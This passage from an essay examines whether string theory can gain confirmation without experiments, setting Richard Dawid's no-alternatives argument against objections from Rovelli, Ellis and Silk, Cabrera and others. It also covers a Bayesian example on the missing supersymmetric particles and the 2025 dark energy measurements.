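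Critics have concentrated on this weak point. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) reports the philosopher Tushar Menon's objection that the argument has a significant effect only if the initial probabilities are implausibly fine-tuned. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that suitable probabilities are plausible in a successful field. The question then becomes whether quantum gravity belongs to the same field as the Standard Model, whose developers had a steady supply of experiments to correct their ideas.

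The independence assumption matters less, since *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (Herzberg 2014) proves a more general theorem without it. A reply subtitled *An empiricist note* makes a deeper objection, that the proof cannot convince anyone who does not already accept non-empirical confirmation. Popper, for example, held that infinitely many rivals always survive, and the theorem does not apply to anyone certain of that.

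Dawid and colleagues would reply that he counted too many rivals, because they treat theories that differ only in a detail, such as the value of a constant, as one theory. By that rule, string theory's 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions presumably count as one theory too. Even a successful argument would then support only the general framework, not any particular solution as the one that describes our universe.

### Objections from physicists

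In *Defend the integrity of physics* (2014), the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk attacked the idea that a sufficiently elegant and explanatory theory needs no experimental tests. Physics Today's *Could the evolution of theoretical physics harm public trust in science?* quotes their rule that "a theory must be falsifiable to be scientific". According to Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science*, they accused string theorists of "moving the goalposts".

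Dawid answers that he uses "confirmation" as Bayesians do, for any increase in probability, however small. He says that no theory in any field has ever been established without empirical tests, and he expects that none will be. Ellis and Silk have a good case against accepting string theory for its elegance, but Dawid does not propose doing so.

Carlo Rovelli works on *loop quantum gravity*, a rival to string theory in which space comes in discrete pieces. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), he thinks that this use of the word "confirmation" hides the difference between reliable and speculative theories. People trust their lives to Newton's mechanics, but no sensible person would do the same with a prediction of string theory. Rovelli grants that physicists have always had non-empirical reasons for preferring some theories, but thinks they need experiments because people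 are blinded by their own beliefs.

Rovelli also argues that string theory has alternatives. Supporters of loop quantum gravity likewise say that their theory is the only option, given their own assumptions. According to Cabrera, Dawid replies that loop quantum gravity describes only gravity and does not try to unify all the forces. This reply helps only if the right theory must unify them, which is the metaphysical assumption that Maxwell found in physics. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) adds that cautious scientists usually claim only that a theory is the best of the available alternatives.

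The track record is also open to question. General relativity is an obvious precedent, but *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) points out that Einstein checked his ideas against Mercury's orbit as he developed them. The Higgs boson is a better precedent, though physicists expected to be able to look for it.

Rovelli lists several predictions by string theorists that turned out wrong, including black holes at the Large Hadron Collider and supersymmetric particles light enough for it to produce. He argues that not finding such particles must lower the probability of string theory, since finding them would have raised it.

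That follows from Bayes' theorem, but the size of the drop depends on how firmly the theory predicted the particles. Suppose somebody gives string theory a 50 per cent chance of being true, and thinks the particles had a 50 per cent chance of turning up if it is false. If string theory gave them a 90 per cent chance of turning up, the failure to find them lowers the theory's probability to 17 per cent. If it gave them only a 55 per cent chance, the theory's probability falls to 47 per cent. String theory does not fix the masses of these particles, and *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) treats it as the basis of only one of seven arguments for expecting them at such energies. Rovelli's claim that the failure lowers belief in the theory "dramatically" therefore needs more support. But string theorists who would have counted the discovery as evidence for the theory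 must count the failure as some evidence against it.

### Working on a theory and believing it

Cabrera thinks much of the quarrel comes from confusing reasons to work on string theory with reasons to believe it. Words such as "trust" and "viable" can refer to either. The critic Peter Woit, for example, treats the theory's lack of predictions as a reason both to give it up and not to believe it, though these are different conclusions. The string theorist Joseph Polchinski calculated a 98.5 per cent probability that the theory is correct, then wrote that such statistics were not the point and that there was fascinating physics to explore.

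Cabrera would keep Dawid's arguments but use them as reasons for further work. If a theory is the only one available, physicists may sensibly develop it even if it is probably wrong. A resemblance to past successes makes it promising, and unexpected explanations show that it might achieve one of the goals of science. It takes much less to justify further work on a theory than to justify believing it. The theory in the first row of the table has a 12 per cent chance of being adequate, and it could still be worth several physicists spending their careers on it.

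The diagnosis fits some of the critics better than it fits Dawid. Cabrera notes that at a 2015 workshop on the subject in Munich, Dawid explicitly called his arguments reasons to believe, having considered and rejected the alternative. Dawid argues that the best reason to work on a theory is usually that it may well be right, and that a probability is worth knowing for its own sake. For example, we value knowing that a comet probably killed the dinosaurs, even if nobody can settle the matter. So he and Cabrera disagree without either of them being confused.

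Both have a point. Physicists do want to know how likely string theory is to be true, but they can decide whether to work on it without agreeing on a figure. Even Rovelli and Lee Smolin, another prominent critic, have said that it is worth pursuing, though they dispute its share of jobs and money. Johansson and Matsubara compare funders to investors who spread their money over several risky ventures, and see no good reason for most of the effort to go to string theory.

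### The debate in 2025 and 2026

String theorists now describe their work in terms closer to Cabrera's position. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid writes that they were overconfident in the 1990s and now usually defend their work as worth pursuing, without stressing that the theory is likely to be correct. He concedes that conceptual progress has slowed markedly over the past 20 years, but thinks the arguments for the theory are no weaker than they were 25 years ago. The slowdown weakens the case for giving string theory most of the available resources, but it doesn't much lower the probability that the theory is true, since a true theory can be hard to complete.

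Two philosophical papers from 2026 further narrow what non-empirical arguments can show. *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (2026) holds that ranking theories by simplicity or similar qualities does not change which of them fit the evidence, though it can change which ones physicists should pursue. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) examines *naturalness*, the principle that a theory should not need finely adjusted constants. It argues that past successes support only the version that was already well grounded, not the looser versions that share its name. Similarly, string theorists who cite the success of the Standard Model have to show that their theory shares whatever made the Standard Model succeed.

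The most relevant new measurement came in March 2025, when the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a telescope survey of millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is changing over time. The evidence was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova data they included, and physicists usually require five for a discovery. Changing dark energy would fit Vafa's conjecture that string theory does not allow it to be constant.

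Even a firm result would not yet test string theory, because nobody has proved the conjecture from the theory's principles. If dark energy turned out to be constant, string theorists could give up the conjecture and keep the theory. And dark energy could change even if string theory were false. A proof of the conjecture would matter more than a better measurement, because string theory would then rule out something astronomers can check, and a Popperian would have to count it as scientific.
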